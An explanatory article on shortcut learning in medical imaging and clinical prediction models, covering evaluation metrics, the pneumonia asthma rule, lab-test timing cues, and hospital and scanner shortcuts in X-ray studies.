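# Shortcut learning in medical imaging and clinical prediction models

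## How clinical models are trained and tested, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its data. In medicine, the answer is usually a diagnosis or an outcome. The cue may be a hospital's marker on an X-ray, a ruler beside a mole, a chest drain in a patient already treated for a collapsed lung, or the time a nurse drew blood. Such a model can score very well on patients from the hospital that supplied its data but do badly elsewhere, or miss patients whose disease nobody has noticed yet. Researchers found the problem in pneumonia risk models in the 1990s, and later in neural networks that analyze X-rays, skin photographs and pathology slides.

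A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient and returns a probability. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of a later event. Two familiar examples, the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for fractures, need only a handful of measurements. An image classifier estimates such a probability from the pixels of a scan. Doctors use the output to decide whom to test further, watch or treat. Collins and colleagues report at least 731 prediction model studies on covid-19 alone in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

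### Learning from labelled patients

Most clinical models are built by supervised learning. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) divides this process into two phases, training and inference. In training, the software processes many examples, each an image or a patient record with a label that states whether the disease is present. The model scores each example, a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. A deep neural network, which is built from many layers of simple arithmetic units, may have millions of these numbers. In inference, the model scores new patients.

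Having doctors label every image usually costs too much, so many projects use a language-processing program to extract labels from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. Radiologists tend to record what matters for the case and leave out borderline findings, so a label can omit a finding that is visible in the image. They also disagree with one another. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In another study they cite, consensus rose from 41.8% after the first independent readings to 96.8% after the readers adjudicated their differences. A later CT scan, laboratory test or biopsy can correct a label or provide the original one.

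Billing codes are another source of labels. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took chest findings from radiology reports and 20 other conditions, including heart failure and diabetes, from the diagnosis codes in hospital records. The hospital assigned those codes at discharge, so some record a condition that doctors confirmed only after the X-ray. The codes also undercount conditions such as obesity and depression.

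This procedure does not specify what counts as medical evidence. The loss depends only on scores and labels, so training strengthens the model's reliance on any feature that lowers the loss, including a shadow in the lung or the letter on a metal token in the corner of the picture. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that the usual method of adjusting the internal numbers also favours simple functions. A token that always looks the same is a simpler predictor than pneumonia, so training often favours the token.

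The cue doesn't have to be plausible. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays, and it predicted with moderate accuracy which patients avoid eating refried beans.

### Measuring performance

A threshold turns a model's score into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Prevalence, the share of patients in a dataset who have the disease, affects other measures, such as accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with 100 patients, 10 of them sick. The model flags 5 of the 10 sick patients and 10 of the 90 healthy ones, so its sensitivity is only 0.50 and its specificity is 0.89. It still classifies 85 of the 100 patients correctly, but a model that called everyone healthy would classify 90 correctly.

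AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.2, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. Some authors call it AUROC or the "c statistic".

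Since AUC depends only on order, dividing all four scores by ten would leave it at 0.75, although the model would give a sick patient a 9% risk instead of 90%. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them have the disease. A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still be badly calibrated there, for instance because the disease is rarer than where the model was trained.

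All of these figures also depend on who the test patients are. In internal validation, researchers test a model on patients from the source that supplied the training data, typically a random portion that they held back. In external validation, the test patients come from hospitals that supplied no training data. In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) also count patients from a later period as external. They describe internal validation as a check that a result is reproducible, and external validation as a check that the model works in other settings. The term "validation" can confuse newcomers, because machine-learning researchers often use "validation data" for the patients on whom they tune a model's settings. Collins and colleagues avoid the word and write "evaluation" instead.

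External tests are still uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 for studies that adapted foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 of 705 studies. Only ten studies reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

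### Shortcuts and overfitting

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), fitted the training pictures, so no test on similar pictures could have shown which one the network was using.

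In a clinical model, a shortcut is a cue the model relies on that predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease. Deciding what counts as evidence can take medical judgement. For example, breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that ignored sex might predict it less accurately. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore use a narrower definition for traits such as age. They call a model's use of a trait a shortcut when it adds little to performance and changes how fairly the model treats different groups.

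Overfitting differs from shortcut learning. An overfitted model has learned quirks of individual training patients that new patients don't share, so its performance drops when researchers test it on held-out patients from the same hospital. A model that relies on a shortcut still does well on that test because the held-out patients carry the same cue.

In a hypothetical dataset, two hospitals each contribute 100 patients, with 40 pneumonia cases at the first and 5 at the second. A model that detects only the hospital gives all patients at the first the same high score and all patients at the second the same low score. The 45 sick and 155 healthy patients form 6,975 pairs, of which 3,800 are in the right order, 300 are in the wrong order and 2,875 are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.75, although the model uses no information about the lungs. Held-out patients from the same two hospitals would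 give about the same AUC, and ten times as many training patients would only make the hospital a more reliable cue. Within either hospital alone, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The hospital is a confounder, a variable associated with both the image and the outcome. Geirhos and colleagues mention a real pneumonia detector that identified hospital systems from X-rays in much this way.

A drop in performance at a new hospital does not by itself prove that the model relies on a shortcut. Kulkarni and colleagues list other causes, including differences in equipment, patients and forms of the disease. For example, a model may have learned valid signs of pneumonia from sharp images but fail to detect them in blurred ones.

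### Correlated, decodable, relied upon

Arguments about shortcuts often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

The weakest claim is that a correlation exists in the data. Anyone can check this without a model by counting how common the cue is among patients with the disease and among those without it. If the cue is not itself evidence of the disease, the correlation is spurious, whether or not any model uses it.

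A further claim is that the cue is decodable, meaning that a model can recover it from the image or from another model's internal features. To show this, researchers train a second classifier to predict the cue and test it on held-out patients. Success proves that the information is there, but a disease model may still not use it.

The claim that a model relies on a cue is the one that matters for patients, and it is the hardest to establish. Establishing it requires an intervention. Researchers can change only the cue in an image and see whether the score changes. They can train several versions of a model that differ in how much of the cue they retain. They can also build a matched test set, in which the cue is equally common among patients with and without the disease, and see how far the AUC falls. On such a set, the AUC of the model above that relies on the hospital cue would fall from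 0.75 to 0.5.

Kim and colleagues used about 230,000 chest X-rays from one American hospital to measure both decodability and a limited form of reliance. From the features that six foundation models computed, a linear classifier could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942. The researchers then subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from sex and retrained the classifiers for ten chest findings. The average AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the average AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 patient characteristics. That drop may partly reflect visible signs, such as an enlarged heart, that a radiologist would use too. The method did not remove all information about sex, since a nonlinear network could still recover it from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97. The experiment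 suggests that linear classifiers made almost no use of the linearly decodable information about sex, but it does not show what a fully retrained network would do.

Brown and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on two versions of a public X-ray dataset. In one, they had removed the age difference between patients with and without fluid, and in the other they had widened it to about 11 years. They then selected models from both groups that encoded age equally well, with an average error of about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age among models trained on the balanced data, compared with 47% among those trained on the skewed data. Measuring only how well age could be decoded from the models would not have revealed this difference.

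Editing an image seems to be the most direct way to test what a model relies on, provided the edit changes only one thing. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to disease-free X-rays, and found that existing models also changed their scores for other diseases. They take this as a sign that models use one disease as a shortcut to another. But for most of the diseases added, radiologists saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the edited images they checked. Some of the changed scores may therefore have correctly reflected unintended changes to the image.

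### Five kinds of clinical shortcut

Most of the cues that researchers have caught models using, or suspect them of using, fall into five kinds.

- Acquisition signals are traces that the scanner, its settings, the view or later processing leave in an image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) gives the maker of an MRI scanner as an example.
- Objects and marks in the picture include rulers, arrows and lettering. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which catalogues such cues, notes that measuring calipers left on a scan can give away the size of a lesion.
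- Treatment artifacts are visible signs that someone has already found and treated the disease, such as the chest tubes that Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, describe on intensive care X-rays.
- Patient demographics such as age, sex and race become shortcuts when a disease is more common in one group in the training data and the model substitutes the group for signs of the disease.
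- Process-of-care variables record what staff did, as opposed to what they measured in the patient: that a doctor ordered a blood test, say, and at what hour.

Some shortcuts belong to more than one kind. For example, the marker on an X-ray taken with a portable machine is part of the image, but it also reflects a decision by staff, who tend to bring the machine to patients too ill to leave their beds.

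Shortcuts differ in how easily an external test exposes them. A model that relied on one hospital's own token will perform worse at the next hospital, where that token is missing. Chest drains look much the same everywhere, so a model that relies on them can pass external validation and still miss patients whose collapsed lung has not been treated with a drain. This is an example of hidden stratification, which is poor performance on an important subgroup that the labels do not distinguish. A model that relies on process-of-care variables can either fail or pass external validation, because doctors everywhere order more tests for patients who worry them, but the habits and rules behind those orders vary between hospitals.

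## Early warnings from patient records, 1997 to 2018

The pneumonia models of the 1990s used patient records, not images. In 1987 pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. A model would estimate each patient's risk of death, and doctors would admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics.

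### Eight models of pneumonia risk

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, other illnesses such as asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. The records held each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may have come after the decision the models were meant to inform.

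The study compared eight models. Logistic regression, the standard method in medicine, computes a weighted sum of the variables and converts it into a probability. The neural network had about 600 adjustable weights. Another method looked up the 400 most similar past patients and counted how many had died. The rest were a rule learner, a simple Bayesian classifier, two methods based on networks of probabilities, and a tree that combined several logistic regressions.

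Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, from the lowest 10% up to the lowest 60%. The error rate was the share of selected patients who had died. They did not report AUCs. When the models selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. At every level, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

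*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives AUCs for these patients. Caruana had also worked on the 1997 study. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and the paper reports that the neural networks did better by about 0.02. It also mentions a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, on a second dataset. Those figures appear to come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), in which the best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. That study covered 2,287 patients, and its models predicted death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care.

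The second gap probably exaggerates the advantage of neural networks. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients, but 0.774 when trained on all 1,601. The researchers suggest that their method of choosing variables may have caused the drop. A rule learner scored 0.851 on the same test patients, which was not statistically significantly different from the best neural network's score.

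### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rule learner worked on the 14,199 patients. One program searched the training records for if-then rules that predicted low risk, such as a rule for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. A second program selected a set of rules according to the penalty for each kind of mistake. With equal penalties, the rules labelled 98.9% of test patients low risk, and 9.8% of those patients died. When the penalty for labelling a patient who died "low risk" was 30 times that for the opposite mistake, the rules labelled only 34.9% low risk, and 1% of those patients died. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, but the clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group.

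On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana and colleagues published the rule in 2015; the 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the variables but do not include it.

The pattern in the data was real, although doctors would expect the opposite because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. They do not report how many patients were sent there. None of the 46 variables in the 1997 study recorded treatment after admission, so a model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care it prompted.

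Acting on the rule could have killed patients. The model was meant to choose people for treatment at home, and the rule would have favoured sending home patients with asthma, who had survived in hospital because they were in intensive care. Because their records covered only hospital patients, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption in 1997, but it fails for patients with asthma.

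Caruana and colleagues mention that the researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma by retraining it without asthma patients or removing the asthma variable. The researchers decided against using the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. They assumed it had picked up the asthma pattern, since the rule learner had, but they had no practical way to check its weights for similar patterns. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the error was a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

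Caruana (2017) applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95. He thought it would still be unsafe to use on patients until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### One curve for each variable

Logistic regression is easy to inspect, but in its basic form it assumes that each extra year of age, or each extra degree of temperature, changes the risk score by the same amount. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve that can take almost any shape. If p is the probability of death, the model has the form

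log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve showing how many points a variable's value adds to or subtracts from the patient's score. A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. The age curve adds about 0.35 points at age 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point. A patient with both and nothing else unusual has a score of about −0.85 and a risk of about 30%.

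The researchers then added ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, which they displayed as heat maps. The full model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.858 on the patients from the 1997 study, compared with 0.854 without the pairs. Random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees and are harder to read, scored 0.846 and 0.849. On this dataset, a model that doctors could read was at least as accurate as those alternatives.

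The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but a clinician can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the curve does not shift the model's average prediction, because each curve averages zero across the training patients. Redrawing it requires medical judgement, because records of asthma patients in intensive care cannot show how high their risk would be at home.

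Other curves looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve was strange because the database stored normal heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients had a value of zero and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

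A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. However, according to the 1997 paper, the database used zero for both normal and missing results. The lower risk could therefore reflect a doctor's decision not to test, a normal result, or both.

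A readable curve only helps if someone recognizes that it is wrong. Researchers on the 1990s project already had readable models but, according to Caruana and colleagues, did not notice the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain. Caruana and colleagues could not explain every feature of their own curves. Risk jumped at about age 67, perhaps because of retirement or a change of insurance, and again at about 86, which might reflect different treatment of very old patients or just noise. They warn against interpreting any of the curves as causal, because adding or removing one variable and retraining can change the curves for others.

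Models with many variables are also harder to inspect. The same paper describes a second model, which used 3,956 variables to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could check all its curves, so the researchers sorted them by their effect on each patient's score. For one patient, whose predicted chance of returning was 93%, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays. Those counts reflect both the patient's illness and decisions to admit the patient.

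### The timing of a blood test

The amount of data in a patient's record can be a sign of illness. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in the fourth category of a standard pre-surgery scale, for severe, life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest category. A researcher who kept only patients with plenty of data would therefore select sicker people.

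In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well laboratory test orders predicted survival. They included all 669,452 eligible patients who visited either of two large Boston hospitals during one year, and examined 272 kinds of test. The outcome was whether the record showed a patient as alive three years after that year ended.

The first analysis considered only whether a patient had received each test, not the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, or 86%. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which included tests common at routine checkups, were associated with better survival.

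Next, they randomly selected one result per patient for each kind of test and fitted separate models to predict survival. One model used the measured value and any flag marking it as abnormally high or low, and another used the hour and day of the order. For patients who had taken the same test before, the researchers also included the earlier test and the time between the two. All the models included age, sex and race. They were generalized additive models, which can account for very high and very low values both being bad signs. In 118 of 174 tests (68%), timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

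White blood cell counts often rise during an infection, and certain cancer treatments can lower them. Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. were less likely to survive (85.4%) than those with an abnormally low count (93.0%) or an abnormally high one (91.4%) at 4 p.m. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival differed even more with the interval between tests. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one, 78.9% survived. When at least a year had passed, more than 95% survived, even if the new count was abnormal.

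Many of the early-morning tests came from patients already staying in hospital, which explained some but not all of the link between the hour of a test and survival. The comparison was only between the timing of a test and one result from that test. A doctor would have much more information, so the comparison does not establish that timing predicts survival better than a full examination. It still shows that a model with access to order times can get much of its accuracy from the behaviour of staff.

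Hospital routines can also create patterns in patient data that look biological. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), a review of research on daily rhythms, describes critically ill patients whose blood sugar seemed to vary over 24 hours. Researchers first attributed the variation to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

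### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

The hour of a blood test is a process-of-care variable, meaning that it describes how staff delivered care. Asthma is a patient characteristic, but its link to survival in the pneumonia data also depended on how staff then treated the patients. Both associations can be accurate and still lead to bad treatment decisions.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma die when hospitals send them all to intensive care, and that 20 would die if sent home. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated as long as hospitals keep sending them to intensive care, and an administrator could use it to forecast deaths. But if doctors send these patients home because of the 5% prediction, the true risk rises to 20% and the prediction becomes wrong, even though the patients are no sicker than before.

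A forecast gives the probability of death under usual care, but doctors deciding whether to admit a patient need to know the probability of death if the patient goes home. Testing on held-out patients measures only the accuracy of the forecast, because those patients also received usual care. External validation has the same weakness if the other hospitals treat asthma patients the same way. The records in the 1997 study came from 78 hospitals, so including more hospitals does not necessarily remove a pattern caused by how patients are treated.

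Collecting data on patients treated at home only partly helps. The 2005 study included such patients, and its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 people in the test set. Only five, or 1.3%, had a serious outcome. But doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 to hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how those patients would have done at home. Their estimate that the model could save almost $1.5 billion a year assumed that outcomes at home would have been the same as in hospital.

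Test timing creates a similar difficulty. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers can learn about patients' health from test timing if they model it explicitly, which is reasonable for forecasts under stable routines. But a model that guides care could change its own inputs. If a low score persuades a doctor not to repeat a blood test, the missing test may lower the next score, even though the patient is no healthier. A hospital that moved its routine blood draws to another hour could also suddenly change its patients' scores. A tool meant to warn doctors early, such as a sepsis alert, adds little if its main evidence is that a doctor was already worried enough to order a test.

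The most direct way to find out whether a model is safe to use is to test what happens when doctors use it. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to assign pneumonia patients at random to home or hospital, since some severely ill people would be sent home. In 1997 they proposed randomizing the doctors instead, showing the model's predictions to only some of them, and comparing the health of the two groups' patients. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors had access to predictions from a mortality model. Use of hospital resources fell, and the trial found no harm to patients' well-being.

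## Hospital and scanner signals in X-rays, 2017 to 2019

A researcher can delete or alter a suspicious variable, such as asthma, in a table of patient records, but an X-ray has no separate variables to edit. The hospital, the scanner and the staff leave traces in the same pixels as the disease, and nobody has listed these traces in advance. When neural networks began to match radiologists on published tests, researchers had rarely checked what the traces contributed to the results.

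### Radiologist-level claims

In 2017 Wang and colleagues released ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Software had extracted labels for 14 findings, including pneumonia, from the radiologists' reports. Later that year, in *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues trained a 121-layer network on these images and claimed that it detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists".

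The claim rested on 420 of the NIH images, which four radiologists at Stanford University labelled independently. The researchers had no better standard for these images, so they compared each reader's answers with the others'. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged images that have the disease) and equals 1 for a perfect reader. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference.

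However, one of the four radiologists scored 0.442, higher than the network. All the scores were low, partly because the radiologists often disagreed. None of them had the patient's history or a side view, which radiologists often have in practice. When tested against the labels from the reports, the network had an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia. That was the best published result for pneumonia on the dataset, but the network's AUC was lower for only one of the other 13 findings. All the test images came from the NIH, so the study could not show how the network would perform at another hospital.

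### Three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network worked on X-rays from other hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had done this for neural networks in radiology. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

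This gap came partly from differences in patients, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of severely ill inpatients, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. It also came partly from differences in labelling, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used.

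The researchers rebuilt the CheXNet design and trained it on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC of each network on held-out images.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
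| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other large one. A shortcut based on telling the two hospitals apart cannot explain these drops, because each network was trained on images from only one of them. Differences in patients, equipment and labelling could explain them, as could cues that vary within a hospital. In Indiana, neither network did significantly worse than on its own hospital's test images. But only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the estimates there are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH network.

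The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but within each hospital it was only about as accurate as the network trained on that hospital alone. In Indiana its AUC was 0.815, significantly below 0.931. This was higher than the AUC of either other network there, although with 39 cases the difference could be chance. Pooling therefore made the internal test a poor guide to performance at a new hospital, but it did not clearly make the network perform worse there.

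### Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone

A model that detects only the hospital, like the hypothetical one described earlier, would give every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Its sensitivity is the share of pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai, and its specificity is the share of the other images that came from the NIH. For a score with only two values, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, is in the right order with probability sensitivity × specificity, and each tie counts as half:

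AUC = sens × spec + ½ [sens × (1 − spec) + (1 − sens) × spec] = ½ (sens + spec)

The test set held 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the prevalences above, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images would show pneumonia. Labeling every Mount Sinai image positive and every NIH image negative would then give a sensitivity of 0.915 (2,869 of 3,134) and a specificity of 0.798 (21,797 of 27,316), for an average of about 0.86.

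Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a model, which they added after outside reviewers had read their analysis. The hand calculation gives 0.857. The two figures probably differ because pneumonia was slightly more common in Mount Sinai's test images than in its whole collection. The paper's accuracy figures imply that nearly 36% of those test images showed pneumonia.

The same counts explain how the pooled AUC could be higher than the AUC within either hospital. About 73% of all pairs compare a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia to an NIH image without it, and sorting by hospital orders all of these correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have correctly ordered about 98% of the pairs that mix the two hospitals, which is almost exactly the share that sorting by hospital alone gets right.

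Recognizing the hospital may not explain all of this. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH images rarely show pneumonia, yet its results imply that it correctly ordered about 89% of the mixed pairs. Mount Sinai's bedridden patients probably looked sicker in general. The increase from 89% to 98% is what suggests a hospital shortcut.

### Changing only the prevalence

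To test that suspicion, Zech and colleagues created five datasets from the NIH and Mount Sinai images. All five had 10,000 patients from each hospital, an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and equal prevalence in men and women. They differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each dataset, then tested it on held-out patients with the same split and on the Indiana images.

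| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence at each hospital, knowing the hospital does not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on test patients from the hospitals it was trained on. In the most skewed datasets, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. The networks trained on those datasets scored far higher on the pooled test than the network trained with equal prevalence, although they had no more cases to learn from. Since only the link between hospital and disease had changed, their higher scores are good evidence that they relied on the hospital.

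The evidence that skewed data reduced performance in Indiana is weaker. The AUC there fell from 0.732 with the balanced dataset to 0.641 with the one most skewed towards Mount Sinai, but the confidence intervals overlap. The paper tests whether each network's pooled result differs from its own Indiana result, but doesn't test whether the Indiana results differ between networks. The experiment establishes that skewed data inflate the internal score, and suggests that the network also learns less about pneumonia from them.

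Researchers often combine data sources when one hospital has too few cases. The same imbalance recurred in an extreme form in the covid-19 datasets of 2020.

### Metal tokens and scanner brands

The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place on or beside the patient to mark the left or right side. The token's appearance and position differed between hospitals, and heat maps of the network's output often highlighted it.

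Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and measured how strongly each region indicated that the image came from the NIH. On average, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. The researchers suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images leave detectable traces in nearly every part of the image.

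A model developed for use at a single hospital can still pick up signals from the scanner. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error on 6,254 test images. The researchers discovered why only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text.

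Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a pneumonia model could have benefited slightly from recognizing the scanner. The wards supplied 28,841 of the 31,076 images, and the formula above gives an AUC of about 0.51 for a model that uses only the department. A hospital that sends its sickest patients to one scanner and its healthiest to another would create a much stronger shortcut.

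### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues looked for shortcuts within one health system. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, taken on 12 scanners from four manufacturers. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. For each image they also had five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 process-of-care variables, including the scanner, the department, the technician and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

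Of these 19 variables, 15 were associated with fracture. A model could also predict every one of them from the image better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for the priority of the order. For fracture itself, the AUC was 0.78. The process-of-care variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image to them did not improve the prediction.

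To find out whether the fracture model relied on such cues, the researchers built matched test sets. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and chose a similar number without one. The AUC was 0.77 when they chose the fracture-free images at random and 0.76 when they matched patients on age and sex. Matching on all five patient variables reduced it to 0.67. Matching on process-of-care variables as well reduced it to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), and the model could no longer distinguish fractured hips from intact ones. Matching only on age and sex, as some studies do, would not have revealed the problem.

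Matching can make a test harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Hip X-rays of older patients who have fallen may be difficult to read even without a fracture, which might explain some of the drop to 0.67. This difficulty would not easily explain a result at chance, since even a weak fracture detector should get more than half of the pairs right.

The result may not apply to other fracture models, because this one had little opportunity to learn what a fracture looks like. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs and did not retrain its inner layers on X-rays. They shrank each image to 299 × 299 pixels and reduced the network's output to ten numbers, from which a logistic regression predicted fracture. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. Only 572 training images showed a fracture, and software assigned the labels from the clinical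 notes. The researchers acknowledge that they simplified the training because they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one.

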